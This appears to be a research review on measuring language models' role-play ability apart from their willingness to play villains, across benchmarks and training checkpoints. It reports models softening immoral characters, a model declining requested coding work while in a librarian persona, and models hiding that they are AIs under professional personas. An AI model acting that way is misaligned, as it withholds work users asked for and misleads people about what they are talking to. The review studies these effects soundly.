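# Separating role-play ability from willingness when comparing versions of a language model

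## What a role-play score mixes together

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict which words come next. People ask these models to play characters, such as a heroine in an interactive novel, a difficult customer in a training exercise, or a survey respondent of a certain age and region. To measure how well a model does this, researchers give it many character descriptions and score what it writes. They use the scores to compare different models and, often, early and late versions of the same model.

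A model can score low because it is unable to play the character or because its training taught it to decline or hold back. Role-play ability is how well a model expresses a character when it tries. Willingness is how readily it attempts a character it can express, and here the term refers to a pattern in the model's answers, not to inner wishes. Training changes both at once, so a score can rise while the model becomes willing to play fewer characters.

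### Checkpoints, stages and personas

Developers train a model in stages and can save a version, called a checkpoint, at any point. In the first and longest stage, the model learns only to predict text, and the result is a base model. A base model does not reliably answer questions. Given a page of a novel, for example, it writes more of the novel. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, commonly by three methods. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. In direct preference optimization (DPO), it learns from pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it practises on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems.

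Some developers release a checkpoint after each stage, so outsiders can see at which stage a behaviour changes. *Represented but misread* (2026), a comparison of base models with their post-trained versions, uses three such releases: OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus 1.5. The order of the stages varies. Apertus 1.5 goes through reinforcement learning before DPO, and one branch of OLMo 3 applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model, with no SFT. One branch can also build on another. OLMo 3 has a "Think" branch for explicit reasoning and an "Instruct" branch for conversation, but according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), SFT for the Instruct branch starts from the Think branch's SFT checkpoint. Any difference between the base model and the first Instruct checkpoint therefore includes the effects of reasoning training.

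A persona is a character, type of person or trait that someone asks a model to express, though the field has no exact definition. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) treats a persona as a behavioural disposition, defined by a verbal description and a scoring rubric. Scoring thousands of answers by hand is slow, so researchers usually use a second language model, called a judge model, to do it. The judge in that study gives each answer two scores from 0 to 100, one for the trait and one for coherence.

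Other studies ask the judge for a single verdict. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, had models play heroes and villains from fiction. Their judge lists every inconsistency with the character and rates its severity from 1 to 5. The score is

S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1M + 0.15T,

where D is the sum of the severity points, M the largest single deduction and T the number of turns the character speaks. A character with two lapses, rated 5 and 3, over ten turns ends at 5 − 4 − 0.5 + 1.5 = 2. The formula has no term for why a lapse occurred.

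Base models and assistants also stand in different relations to the characters they might play. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, describe a base model as a mixture of the many people who wrote its training text. Let c be the conversation so far, u the next remark, and z the state of the speaker: personality, mood, beliefs, aims. Then

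p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz.

This is an average over all the speakers who might be talking, weighted by how well each fits the conversation. Post-training changes the weights. Developers want an assistant to sound the same across conversations, so the personality part of z largely stops depending on c, and one voice dominates. That voice is the default assistant character, the helpful AI persona that a post-trained model adopts when given no other. This picture is idealised, but it suggests why the two versions fail differently. A base model can drift from one speaker to another, while a post-trained model is more likely to revert to the default character.

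### Five ways to fail at a character

The most basic failure is incoherent text, where the speaker changes mid-reply or the scene turns into an unrelated web page. Base models are prone to this. Kang and colleagues compared seven base models with their post-trained counterparts on five collections of dialogue. The base models predicted people's next remarks more accurately, but they occasionally produced remarks that belonged to some other conversation. Incoherence is a failure of ability, but of a general ability that a model needs for writing a recipe as much as for playing a villain.

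A model can also write good text in answer to the wrong request, which is a failure to follow instructions rather than a failure to role-play. Given a character sheet and a question, a base model may write a second character sheet, because a document full of character sheets would continue that way. Psychologists call the extra work that a test imposes on top of the skill under study "task demands". Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, measured the effect of these demands by testing the same knowledge in two ways. For grammar, they asked models which of two sentences was more correct, and separately checked which sentence the model gave the higher probability. Models scored lower on the explicit question, and the gap was widest in those with fewer parameters and less training. The same clumsy prompt therefore lowers a weaker checkpoint's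 score more than a stronger one's.

A model can also play a character badly because it lacks knowledge of that character. If it has learned nothing about Iago, it will write something fluent but generic. This is the failure that a test of role-play ability should catch.

An open refusal, in which the model says it will not or cannot play the part, concerns willingness. The word "cannot" doesn't show that the model lacks the ability, since a model can learn it as a stock phrase for declining. A single round of training can increase both refusals and knowledge. In one of the models in *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026), supervised fine-tuning on role-play data raised the score for knowledge of the fictional world from 1.90 to 38.10 and the score for safe refusal in adversarial dialogues from 42.49 to 73.51. Character consistency hardly changed across the report's general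 role-play tests, so someone who saw only that score would miss both changes.

Softening, in which the model accepts the part but plays it milder than the description asks without saying so, is harder to attribute to either inability or unwillingness. In an example from Yi and colleagues, Maeve, a queen who lives by charm and deceit, tries to talk her way into the tower of Erawan, a suspicious and calculating king. The Chinese model GLM-4.6 wrote a guarded battle of wits, and the judge took off 8 points. Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model, wrote a shouting match with insults and physical threats, and lost 16. The researchers suspect safety training, which may penalise deceptive language more heavily than ordinary aggression. They may well be right, but a writer unable to write intrigue would also fall back on shouting, and the text alone is not enough to tell which explanation is correct.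 To separate real limits from refusals, the study's prompt tells the model that it is "an expert actor". This may well reduce open refusals, but it cannot reveal whether a model that has accepted the part is holding back.

The shouting match is also louder than the scene called for, so "milder" describes only half of what went wrong. Maeve has too little guile and too much rage. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, have a way of writing this down. For a capability, more is always better, and the chance of success on a task is

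P = σ(a(θ − b)),

where θ is the model's level, b the difficulty of the task, a the steepness of the curve and σ the S-shaped logistic function. A propensity, meaning a tendency such as risk-taking, has to fall inside a band from b₁ to b₂. The chance of success is then proportional to

σ(a(θ − b₁)) × σ(a(b₂ − θ)),

which drops away on both sides. A character description sets bands of this sort for cruelty, candour and temper, and a softened villain sits below one of them. The same researchers note that existing tests of propensities often mix them with capability or with refusal. Their own remedy was to write deliberately easy questions, so that a wrong answer could hardly come from lack of skill. It is difficult to see what the easy version of Maeve would be, because writing convincing deceit takes skill in itself.

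### Splitting the score

A little arithmetic separates some of these failures:

success rate = (share of prompts that the model attempts coherently) × (share of those attempts that are convincing).

The following figures are invented. A base model and its post-trained version each receive the same 100 villain prompts.

| | Base model | Post-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Incoherent answers | 50 | 0 |
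| Open refusals | 0 | 30 |
| Coherent attempts | 50 | 70 |
| Convincing attempts | 40 | 63 |
| Success rate | 0.50 × 0.80 = 40% | 0.70 × 0.90 = 63% |

The raw score and the refusal count don't show whether the model's range of characters has narrowed. The rise in the score from 40 to 63 could suggest that the model has learned to play more villains, while the rise in refusals from 0 to 30 could suggest that it has given some up. Suppose the prompts cover ten villains, with ten prompts each, and the base model managed every villain at least some of the time. The same score of 63 and count of 30 refusals could then arise in two ways. If the refusals fall evenly, three to a villain, the post-trained version still plays all ten villains and on the whole plays them better. If the refusals all fall on the same three villains, it plays only seven.

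Each of the two factors also mixes ability with willingness. Incoherence, misreading and open refusal all lower the share of coherent attempts, so a tester has to count them separately, as the table does for two of them. Ignorance and softening both lower the share of convincing attempts, and no simple count can separate them. The 80% and the 90% also describe different sets of prompts. The post-trained version scored 90% on the 70 prompts it accepted, and the 30 it refused may well have been the nastiest and most difficult, although a tester can put bounds on what those missing attempts would have shown.

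The opposite error is to conclude from the base model's 50 incoherent answers that it could not play a villain and that post-training created the ability. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, call the general mistake "auxiliary oversight", which means treating every failure on a test as proof that the competence is missing, when something else may have caused the failure. One of their examples is the mirror test, in which an animal shows self-recognition by removing a mark that it can see only in its reflection. An animal that recognizes itself but does not care about the mark will fail.

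Some evidence suggests that base models can do more than their average answer shows. Kang and colleagues built "tandem" models, in which a base model writes several candidate remarks and an assistant model picks one without editing it. The tandems had the best overall accuracy and diversity in the study, and the base model wrote every remark they used. These were remarks by ordinary people in conversation, so the result may not carry over to villains. Moskvoretskii and colleagues face the most extreme version of the problem, because their method doesn't work on the broken text that very early checkpoints produce. They allow that personas may exist in those checkpoints before anyone can detect them. That leaves the question open, and counting every garbled answer as a hidden villain would be as wrong as ruling personas out.

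### What "able but unwilling" means

When we call a model able but unwilling to play a villain, we are making a conditional claim that it would succeed if it tried. Philosophers have analysed human abilities in much the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on abilities gives the standard formula, that S has the ability to A if and only if S would A if S tried to A, and then discusses the problems with it.

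A good golfer can miss an easy putt that she presumably had the ability to make. She tried and failed, so the conditional "if she tries, she will succeed" is false of that putt. Similarly, one poor portrayal of a villain is weak evidence about a model's ability to role-play, so a claim about that ability has to concern how often the model succeeds over many prompts and repeated answers.

The philosopher Keith Lehrer, however, describes a man with a pathological aversion to red sugar balls, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. The man would take one if he chose to, but he is incapable of choosing to. That conditional is true of him, yet it still sounds wrong to say he is able to take one. A model that refused to play a villain under every prompt anyone could devise would be in a similar position, and whether to call it unwilling or unable would be largely a matter of wording.

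Most models are not so consistent, and a comparison with packaging suits them better. A crystal glass stuffed with styrofoam is still fragile, even though it would not break if struck. Philosophers say that the packing masks the glass's disposition to break. Training a model to refuse may similarly mask its role-play skill without reducing it. The training may also reduce the skill, and a refusal alone does not show which has happened.

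It is hard to test whether a model could play a character if it were willing, because a refusal leaves no attempt to score. The experimenter has to change the conditions until the model plays the part, and the change can alter the ability being tested. Sample dialogue in the prompt may teach the model the character. In the extreme case, almost any model would seem able if the prompt contained the villain's whole speech and a request to copy it. Further training produces a different model from the one being tested. Steering, which means adding a direction to the model's internal activity while it writes, may add cruelty that the model could not have drawn from the description by itself. A fair test would remove only the reluctance, but there is no general way to confirm that a method does this. Researchers can instead test the same model on benign control personas, which are harmless characters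 that give it no reason to hold back, but those scores show how well it can play villains only if villains are no harder to write than heroes.

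## Heroes, villains and invented characters

Heroes are a fair control for villains only if both are about equally hard to play and about equally familiar to the model. Researchers have tested both conditions, first with characters from novels and then with characters that could not have been in any model's training data.

### Eight hundred characters from novels

Yi and colleagues built a benchmark called Moral RolePlay to test whether models can play bad people convincingly. They took characters from CoSER, a collection of scenes from well-known novels, and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sort them into four moral levels. Level 1 contains moral paragons such as Jean Valjean. Level 2 contains characters who mean well but have failings or use questionable methods. Level 3 contains egoists, who put their own interests first but are not necessarily malicious, and Level 4 contains villains such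 as Joffrey Baratheon, who set out to do harm. Villains made up only 2.6% of the 54,591 portrayals in CoSER, so the researchers drew a test set of 800 characters, 200 from each level.

Each model received a character profile, a description of the scene and the "expert actor" prompt, with no sample dialogue. A judge model then applied the formula from the previous section, which deducts half a mark for each severity point. Across 18 models from 2025, the average scores were 3.21 for paragons, 3.14 for flawed-but-good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. The 0.59 drop from paragons to villains is modest, equivalent to a little more than one extra severity point per character, but all 18 models scored lower on villains.

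Nearly three quarters of the fall, 0.43, comes between the flawed-but-good characters and the egoists, and only 0.09 comes between the egoists and the villains. Some models scored slightly higher on villains than on egoists, including Alibaba's Qwen3-Max (2.33 against 2.18), OpenAI's o3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2. If the main obstacle were a reluctance to write cruelty or violence, we would expect the largest fall between the egoists and the villains. The models seem to have at least as much trouble with plain selfishness.

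The fall was about the same whether the prompt told the model that it was the character or that it was playing the character. It also hardly changed when the seven models with a reasoning mode wrote out their thinking before answering. With reasoning on, the average for paragons stayed at 3.23, the average for villains went from 2.59 to 2.57, and the average for flawed-but-good characters went from 3.14 to 3.09. Yi and colleagues suggest that reasoning may make models overcautious, but caution about immoral content should lower the scores for villains most, and flawed-but-good characters lost more. With differences this small, the safest reading is that reasoning made no difference.

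### What the heroes control for

Yi and colleagues also published a leaderboard that ranks the models on villains alone. Grok 4, from xAI, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in its reasoning mode both scored 2.54. Their scores on the moral paragons show that they tied for different reasons.

| Model | Paragons | Villains | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 3.41 | 2.96 | 0.45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.42 | 2.75 | 0.67 |
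| Grok 4 | 2.87 | 2.54 | 0.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (reasoning) | 3.35 | 2.54 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.26 | 2.41 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-Max | 2.83 | 2.33 | 0.50 |

Grok 4 was a fairly weak role-player in general, and its score fell only a little further on villains. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was a good role-player, but its score fell a lot on villains. Qwen3-Max came last on the villain leaderboard, but it also came last on paragons, and its drop was smaller than average. Someone who saw only the villain leaderboard could easily mistake its weak role-play for reluctance to play villains.

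Subtracting one score from the other removes whatever affects both kinds of character equally, such as the wording of the prompt, the strictness of the judge and the model's general fluency. Calculating this drop for two checkpoints of one model shows whether it has grown, a comparison called difference-in-differences. The control characters can come from novels or be harmless historical figures such as Marie Curie.

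The subtraction cannot separate reluctance from any extra difficulty that affects only the villains. Yi and colleagues argue that villains are more complex parts because they combine malice with neutral traits such as ambition and cunning. If so, a model with no reluctance would still show some drop, and we can't estimate its size from the paragons alone.

### Safety training as the explanation

Yi and colleagues attribute the drop to safety training, the part of post-training that teaches a model to be honest and to avoid causing harm. They point out that Anthropic's Claude models, which have a reputation for strong safety training, rank low on villains despite being excellent chatbots. The comparison with the paragons is weak evidence for a link between safety training and poor villains. The average drop is 0.72 for the four Claude entries and 0.56 for the other fourteen, but the four entries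 are two models, each with reasoning on and off, and DeepSeek-V3 has the largest drop.

The comparison with general chatbot rankings is even weaker. The Arena is a public leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. GLM-4.6 came first on villains and tenth in the Arena, while Claude Opus 4.1 in its reasoning mode shared first place in the Arena and came fourteenth on villains. Yi and colleagues conclude that being good at helpful conversation may conflict with playing villains well. Their figures give a correlation of about 0.04 between Arena scores and villain scores, but the correlation with scores for moral paragons is only about 0.23, so Arena scores are also a poor predictor of how well a model plays heroes. The 18 models also have similar Arena scores, from 1380 to 1451, which makes any relationship hard to detect.

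The first version of the study, from November 2025, also breaks the results down by character trait. Yi and colleagues found that characters with negative traits lost the most marks, with an average penalty of 3.41 against 3.23 for neutral traits and 3.16 for positive ones. They emphasise traits such as "Manipulative" and "Deceitful", which conflict with a model's training to be honest. But "Loyal" did just as badly:

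| Trait | Paragons | Flawed-but-good | Egoists | Villains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal | 3.43 | 3.42 | 3.59 | 3.74 |
| Manipulative | none | 3.06 | 3.42 | 3.39 |
| Impulsive | 2.83 | 3.02 | 3.19 | 3.25 |

There is no obvious reason why safety training would stop a model from playing a loyal hero. Perhaps loyalty and manipulation are both hard to play because they show in how a character treats other people over a whole scene rather than in any single line. In the "Impulsive" row, the penalty rises steadily from paragons to villains even though the trait is the same, so these figures also partly reflect the kind of character that tends to have a trait.

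Among the villains, models did well with Francis Begbie, the violent and irritable bully of *Trainspotting* (an average penalty of 1.29), and badly with Roger of Conté, a deceitful plotter from a fantasy novel (3.84). Like Maeve's shouting match, this difference fits a trained reluctance to deceive and a lack of skill equally well. There are also large exceptions to the pattern of deceitful villains being harder to play. The villain with the highest penalty, at 3.88, is John Beecham of *The Alienist*, whose listed traits include violence, paranoia and cruelty but not manipulation. Lilith, a manipulative character in *City of Glass*, got only 1.89. "Manipulative" is a listed trait of four of the five hardest villains and three of the five easiest, including Begbie. This is only a guess, but a loud and distinctive voice may be easier to imitate than a withdrawn one.

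A more basic limit is that all 18 models are finished assistants, with no base models or intermediate checkpoints, and that the researchers don't count refusals separately. The results are consistent both with safety training making models hold back and with villains being harder to write.

### Motives matter more than temperament

Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026) come closer to separating these explanations in *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, an earlier version of which appeared in January 2026 as *Fame Fades, Nature Remains*. They wrote profiles of 211 characters using a single 28-field template covering personal details, personality, relationships, motives and abilities. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated the morality of each profile out of 10. Characters with scores of 5 or less counted as immoral, which gave 106 moral and 105 immoral characters. The moral and immoral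 profiles were similar in length, at about 609 and 570 words respectively.

Five openly available models then played the characters in two tests. In PersonaGym, a model answers single interview questions in character and receives a score from 1 to 5. In the CoSER test, which is scored in the same way as Moral RolePlay, three characters act out an 18-turn scene, and a judge deducts marks for flaws in human-likeness, fidelity to the profile and quality of the story. Every model scored lower with immoral characters, by 0.20 to 0.35 points in the interviews and 5.9 to 9.2 points in the scenes, where most averages were between 20 and 45. The scenes are probably the better evidence, because one of the five interview scores is for "toxicity control", and a model may well lose marks there for playing a villain faithfully.

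To check that immorality itself was responsible, the researchers rewrote the profiles. They kept each character's personal details, such as age and occupation, and reversed the moral content of everything else. When the model Qwen3-235B played moral characters who had become immoral, its score in the scenes fell by 22.17 points. When it played immoral characters who had become moral, its score rose by only 3.47. Immorality alone can't explain both figures. The rewriting probably did some damage of its own, for instance because the new motives clashed with the old personal details. Suppose that this damage, r, is the same in both directions, and that the effect of immorality is m. Then

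m + r = 22.17 and m − r = 3.47,

so m is about 12.8 and r about 9.4. The same calculation for DeepSeek-V3.2 gives 10.8 and 9.1. Immorality therefore has a substantial effect on this assumption, but a good deal less than 22 points.

Scores stayed fairly stable when characters had unattractive personality traits, such as disagreeableness. They fell most when characters had immoral motives, especially bad goals and values, with relationships and abilities in between. Reversing only the motives of moral characters lowered Qwen3-235B's score by 12.17 points. This agrees with the large drop for egoists in Moral RolePlay. A checkpoint comparison that varied only temperament, such as a cheerful character against a gloomy one, could therefore miss most of the problem.

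### One model at three stages of training

Jun and colleagues also ran the test that Moral RolePlay lacks, giving the same CoSER scenes to checkpoints of one model, OLMo-3.1-32B, after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO and after RLVR.

| | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score, moral characters | 19.70 | 25.42 | 26.81 |
| Overall score, immoral characters | 15.37 | 17.79 | 20.28 |
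| Fidelity to profile, moral characters | 15.88 | 16.67 | 15.24 |
| Fidelity to profile, immoral characters | 13.44 | 7.01 | 7.58 |

Fidelity to the immoral profiles nearly halved during DPO, but the overall score for immoral characters still increased because the judge's score for story quality in those scenes rose from 26.66 to 39.95. The overall score increases at every stage, so someone who tracked only that score would miss the drop in fidelity and conclude that post-training had made the model better at playing villains.

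Fidelity to the moral characters rose slightly during DPO, so the model had not become worse at following character profiles in general. The gap in fidelity between moral and immoral characters grew from 2.44 points after SFT, which was not statistically significant, to 9.66 after DPO. RLVR narrowed it to 7.66, mostly because fidelity to the moral characters fell.

This is much better evidence than a ranking of models from different companies, because most of what varies between those models stays the same here. But it comes from one model family, and the test did not include the base model. A scene also counted as immoral if two of its three characters were, so the immoral group includes some well-behaved characters. DPO teaches preferences about many things besides safety, including style and friendliness, so the result shows that preference training weakened the model's villains but doesn't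 isolate the effect of safety training.

Did the model lose the ability, or did it start to hold back? Jun and colleagues have a method that bears on this, although they designed it to improve villains and not to diagnose them. At each step a model gives every possible next word a score. They compute these scores twice, once with the full profile (z₁) and once with a profile that leaves out the immoral fields (z₂), and then use

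z = z₁ + α(z₁ − z₂)

with α set to 1. Any word that the immoral fields make more likely gets an extra push. For James Moriarty, the shortened profile leaves out his goal of building a criminal empire but keeps his exceptional control over his emotions, so the method strengthens the influence of the goal. It involves no further training and no sample dialogue.

With the method switched on, fidelity to immoral characters rose from 6.39 to 14.38 in Qwen3-8B and from 15.78 to 24.38 in Mistral Small. Fidelity to moral characters changed much less, from 11.39 to 13.91 and from 27.12 to 26.22 respectively. The models had evidently processed the immoral parts of the profiles but given them too little weight, which looks more like softening than ignorance. Playing villains better did not require much harmful text, since a safety classifier flagged under 0.7% of the immoral characters' remarks even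 with the method on. By contrast, a prompt that told Qwen3-8B to stay in character raised its overall score for immoral characters only from 18.88 to 19.70, and lowered its score for moral ones. An instruction such as "you are an expert actor" therefore probably leaves most softening in place.

The method also has a weakness as a test of willingness. It would help any model that gives too little weight to the immoral fields, whatever the reason, including one that reads long profiles poorly. Jun and colleagues did not apply it to the OLMo checkpoints, though doing so would be useful. If it brought the DPO checkpoint back up to the fidelity of the SFT checkpoint, that would suggest DPO had masked the skill rather than removed it.

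Strengthening the immoral parts of a profile raised the judge's scores, which suggests that the judge is not simply biased toward nice characters. Human raters also gave immoral characters lower scores in a small evaluation of Qwen3-8B and Mistral Small, although only one person rated each sample.

### Famous characters and hidden names

A model may play Sherlock Holmes well because it can turn a description into a performance, or because it has read a lot about Sherlock Holmes. To separate these explanations, Jun and colleagues included 109 characters from 34 well-known films, series and animations, and 102 invented ones. They made the invented characters the same way as the famous ones, by having one model write stories about them and another summarise the stories into profiles.

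Fame made little difference to the scores. In the interviews, famous characters scored at most 0.07 points higher than invented ones. In the scenes, invented characters scored higher with all five models, though the difference was statistically significant only for DeepSeek-V3.2. The researchers also varied the length of the scenes from 6 to 24 turns with three of the models. Any advantage the famous characters had faded as the scenes grew longer, because the models played them less well, while their portrayals of invented characters held steady or improved. One possible reason is that a longer scene gives the model more information about an invented character. Another is that the model's prior knowledge of a famous character starts to compete with the profile it was given.

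Measurements of attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text, give some support to the second explanation. Qwen3-8B attended more to its own earlier writing, relative to the length of that writing, when it played famous characters than when it played invented ones. But this attention rose by the same amount for both groups as the scenes grew from 6 to 24 turns, so it could help explain a constant difference between them, but not why the difference changes.

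*FURINA* (2025), a benchmark with customisable characters, found a much larger advantage for fame. Every model did better with established characters than with invented ones. The advantage on the English questions ranged from 0.04 points for Qwen3-8B to 19.02 for DeepSeek-R1, and it tended to be larger for models with reasoning modes. The character profiles may explain the difference between the two studies. Jun and colleagues used long profiles, with 135 to 160 separate facts on average, so models had less need to fill gaps from memory. They say that fame may still matter when profiles are short or poor.

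A cheaper way to reduce the influence of memory is to hide the character's name. Peng and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation*, replaced the name with a placeholder wherever it appeared in the prompt, and restored it before scoring so that the change would not affect the evaluation. On CharacterEval, a Chinese benchmark with 77 characters and scores from 1 to 5, average consistency with the character changed as follows:

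| Model | Name shown | Name hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.251 | 3.229 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.907 | 2.913 |
| GPT-4o | 2.884 | 2.792 |

Only the fall for GPT-4o was statistically significant. Peng and Chen conclude that names carry important information, and answers written with the name did win more often in direct comparisons on another benchmark. But on CharacterEval the effect is small and depends on the model.

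Memory may still matter a lot despite this result, because a model can recognize a character whose name is hidden. In one of Peng and Chen's examples, the model plays Draco Malfoy without his name, but Professor McGonagall asks the question and mentions Potter and Quidditch. Any model trained on *Harry Potter* could identify the speaker from these clues. Replacing the name with a placeholder may also lower the score simply because placeholders are unusual in character profiles.

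Ordinary substitute names avoid the oddness of a placeholder but can also change a model's decisions. *ABHBench* (2026), a test of moral decisions, includes scenes from the video game *Detroit: Become Human* and renamed the characters to check whether models were relying on online walkthroughs. With the new names, GPT-4o's decisions hardly changed, while GPT-4.1 chose to shoot 13 percentage points more often in one version of the test and no more often in another. The changes had no consistent direction across models, which counts against the idea that the models were recalling the walkthroughs.

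### Holding character knowledge fixed

These findings matter for comparing checkpoints because training can change what a model knows about a character. In the KuaiRP report, for example, supervised fine-tuning on role-play data sharply raised one model's knowledge of fictional worlds. Suppose a later checkpoint was trained on many plot summaries that describe heroes in detail but say little about villains. It will play heroes better and villains no differently. The drop from heroes to villains will grow, and the model will seem more reluctant to play villains when it has only learned more about heroes.

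The opposite error is just as possible. If the new training text happens to cover the villains in the test, the model may play them better because it has been trained on more text about them, and this could hide a real increase in softening. An imbalance of this kind is plausible because villains are scarce in the novels behind Moral RolePlay, so a model's earlier training text probably contained less about them.

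Testers can measure each checkpoint's knowledge of the characters separately from its role-play. *RoleEval* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2023) has 6,000 multiple-choice questions about 300 real and fictional people, 20 for each. Seventeen of the 20 ask about basic facts, and three require the model to combine several facts, such as the order of events in a character's life. For open models, the researchers compare the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D as the next word. The model doesn't have to hold a conversation or stay in character, so the test works on base models too. GPT-4 led on internationally known figures, while Chinese models did best on figures popular in China, so a single score for "character knowledge" would be too coarse. A tester should check the model's knowledge of the particular heroes and villains in the role-play test.

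A tester could use such a check to keep only the characters that both checkpoints can answer questions about roughly equally well. But an early checkpoint may answer well about only a few characters, which would leave a small and unusual set. And a model that can answer questions about Iago may not be able to write like him.

Invented characters avoid the problem of unequal knowledge, because they can't have appeared in either checkpoint's training data. For a fair comparison, the invented heroes and villains should have profiles of similar length and detail, as they did in the study by Jun and colleagues. It would also help to have people check how wicked the villains are, because a safety-trained model may write mild ones, and a test with mild villains would underestimate how much another model holds back.

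The drawback of invented characters is that the model must rely entirely on the profile to play them. *FURINA* attributes the lower scores of invented characters largely to weaker instruction following, which post-training improves a great deal. A base model may therefore fail with an invented villain because it doesn't treat the profile as something to act on, rather than because it is reluctant or lacks knowledge. Testing the model on an invented hero with an equally long profile shows how much of the failure comes from this, provided that the base model can do the task well enough to get a meaningful score.

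## Keeping the assistant identity without refusing

A model can accept a role and still answer as an AI. If told to play a lawyer, it may say that it is a language model and then offer legal help. A count of refusals misses this behavior because the model hasn't refused, and a judge of role-play may mistake it for a lack of skill. This behavior also differs from softening, because the model openly keeps the default assistant character and treats the role as little more than a job title.

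### How Personascope scores a character

In June 2026, Berczi, Kim and colleagues released Personascope, a test that can detect this. A tester chooses a model, a character and a way of giving the model that character, such as a system prompt (an instruction that comes before the conversation). The model then answers 30 items. Each item pairs a prompt, or a short series of prompts, with a scoring rubric, and GPT-4.1 judges the answers. An item's score, from 0 to 1, is the share of answers in the category of interest.

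Some of the items are combined into two overall scores, persona-adoption depth and value drift. Persona-adoption depth covers what the model says it is. It combines how often the model introduces itself as the character, avoids calling itself an AI, and fails to acknowledge that it is role-playing with how well it stays in character under pressure and whether it puts the character ahead of the assistant role. Value drift covers what the model will do, and it has six measures. Two come from harmful requests, one from a nine-turn conversation that returns to a harmful topic after several turns in character, and two from questions about power and morality. The last checks whether the model claims knowledge the character could not have, such as insisting, as Voldemort, that he has mastered a modern programming language.

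The characters are Voldemort, Stalin, Darth Vader and Marie Curie, the benign control. A model can adopt Curie deeply and still show almost no value drift, because five of the six drift measures concern refusals and harmful views, and her persona includes neither. This makes her a useful control for depth, but the drift score cannot show whether a model played her vividly or ignored the instruction to play her.

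With a system prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 reached a depth of 0.35, compared with 0.96 for Llama-3.3-70B. Claude rarely refused the identity questions outright and more often answered them as an assistant. It scored 0.43 for introducing itself as Voldemort, compared with 0.95 for GPT-4.1. Counting only refusals on these questions would make Claude look almost fully willing to play the role.

Depth is not the same as role-play ability. One item asks the model to step out of any character and say what it really is, and a model loses marks for complying. Another asks directly whether the model is role-playing. A model that always introduced itself as Voldemort and played him perfectly, but answered honestly when asked about the role-play, would get full marks on the first two measures of depth and none on the other three. If all five counted equally, its depth would be 0.40, close to Claude's. Some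 of Claude's low score could therefore reflect honesty about role-playing rather than poor acting. Honesty can't be the whole explanation, because Claude often dropped the character when asked only "Who are you?"

### Disposition or weak prompt-following

Berczi and colleagues describe all four of Claude's system-prompt characters as shallow, including Curie. Reluctance to play villains could explain why Voldemort is shallow, but not why Curie is. The remaining explanations are that Claude may tend to keep its assistant identity whatever the character, or that it may give system prompts less weight than the other models do. Either one would make Curie shallow, so the Curie result can't distinguish between them. Berczi and colleagues think Anthropic's character training and safety training are the likely cause, but they did not test a version of Claude without that training.

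Other studies count against the idea that Claude models simply ignore personas. Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, gave 15 models 100 everyday personas and a 30-question moral questionnaire with ratings from 0 to 5. For each question q, they averaged a model's ratings within each persona and took the standard deviation of those averages across the personas, τ_q. A model's moral susceptibility is the average over the questions:

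S = (1/30) Σ τ_q.

A model that ignored the personas would score close to zero. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.747, slightly above the two Llama 4 models (0.667 and 0.706) and below GPT-4.1 (0.821). Claude was also much more consistent. When it answered the same question as the same persona ten times, its ratings typically varied by about 0.01 points, compared with about 0.2 for the Llama models.

Claude was evidently using the persona descriptions, at least when nobody asked it who it was. But this evidence has gaps. Susceptibility measures how far the ratings moved, not whether they moved in the right direction for the persona. Costa and colleagues also dropped any persona for which a model did not give a complete set of ratings, which could hide some unwillingness. And the Llama 4 models are different from the Llama model that Berczi and colleagues tested.

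A larger Claude model did the opposite of Claude Haiku. In *The Librarian Who Refused to Code*, Salomon, Israel and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 a several-paragraph biography of a research librarian, with no instructions about coding, and then asked for code. In 55 of 60 answers, Claude said in character that it was a librarian or otherwise not a programmer, and in 12 it wrote no code. Its average score on the coding tests fell from 0.92 without a persona to 0.67 with the librarian persona. GPT-5.5 did neither and scored 0.95.

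An automatic refusal counter could easily record those 12 answers as unwillingness, even though the model was staying in character too closely. A refusal can be part of the role-play, so a judge needs to determine whether the assistant or the character is declining. Salomon and colleagues noticed this behaviour only after collecting the answers, so it still needs a test designed to measure it.

Claude can also accept some new identities readily. In the Personascope researchers' July 2026 follow-up, *does distilling claude carry the persona with it*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted the instruction "you are Kimi", the name of a Chinese AI model, in all ten runs. Opus readily claimed to be a human librarian, which is evidence against the idea that Claude models accept other AI identities but resist human ones. These results come from three different Claude models with three kinds of prompt, so we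 can't combine them into a single account of what Claude does.

A better test would keep the model fixed and vary what the prompt permits. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) does this with sixteen open models. Under neutral prompts, the models acknowledged being AIs in at least 99.8% of answers, but when assigned professional personas such as neurosurgeon or financial advisor, they did so in only 36.2%. Adding an instruction to answer honestly if asked about their true nature raised disclosure from 22.7% to 66.6%, while a general instruction to be honest raised it only to 26.2%. The models could disclose that they were AIs, and much of the difference came from how they interpreted what the prompt allowed.

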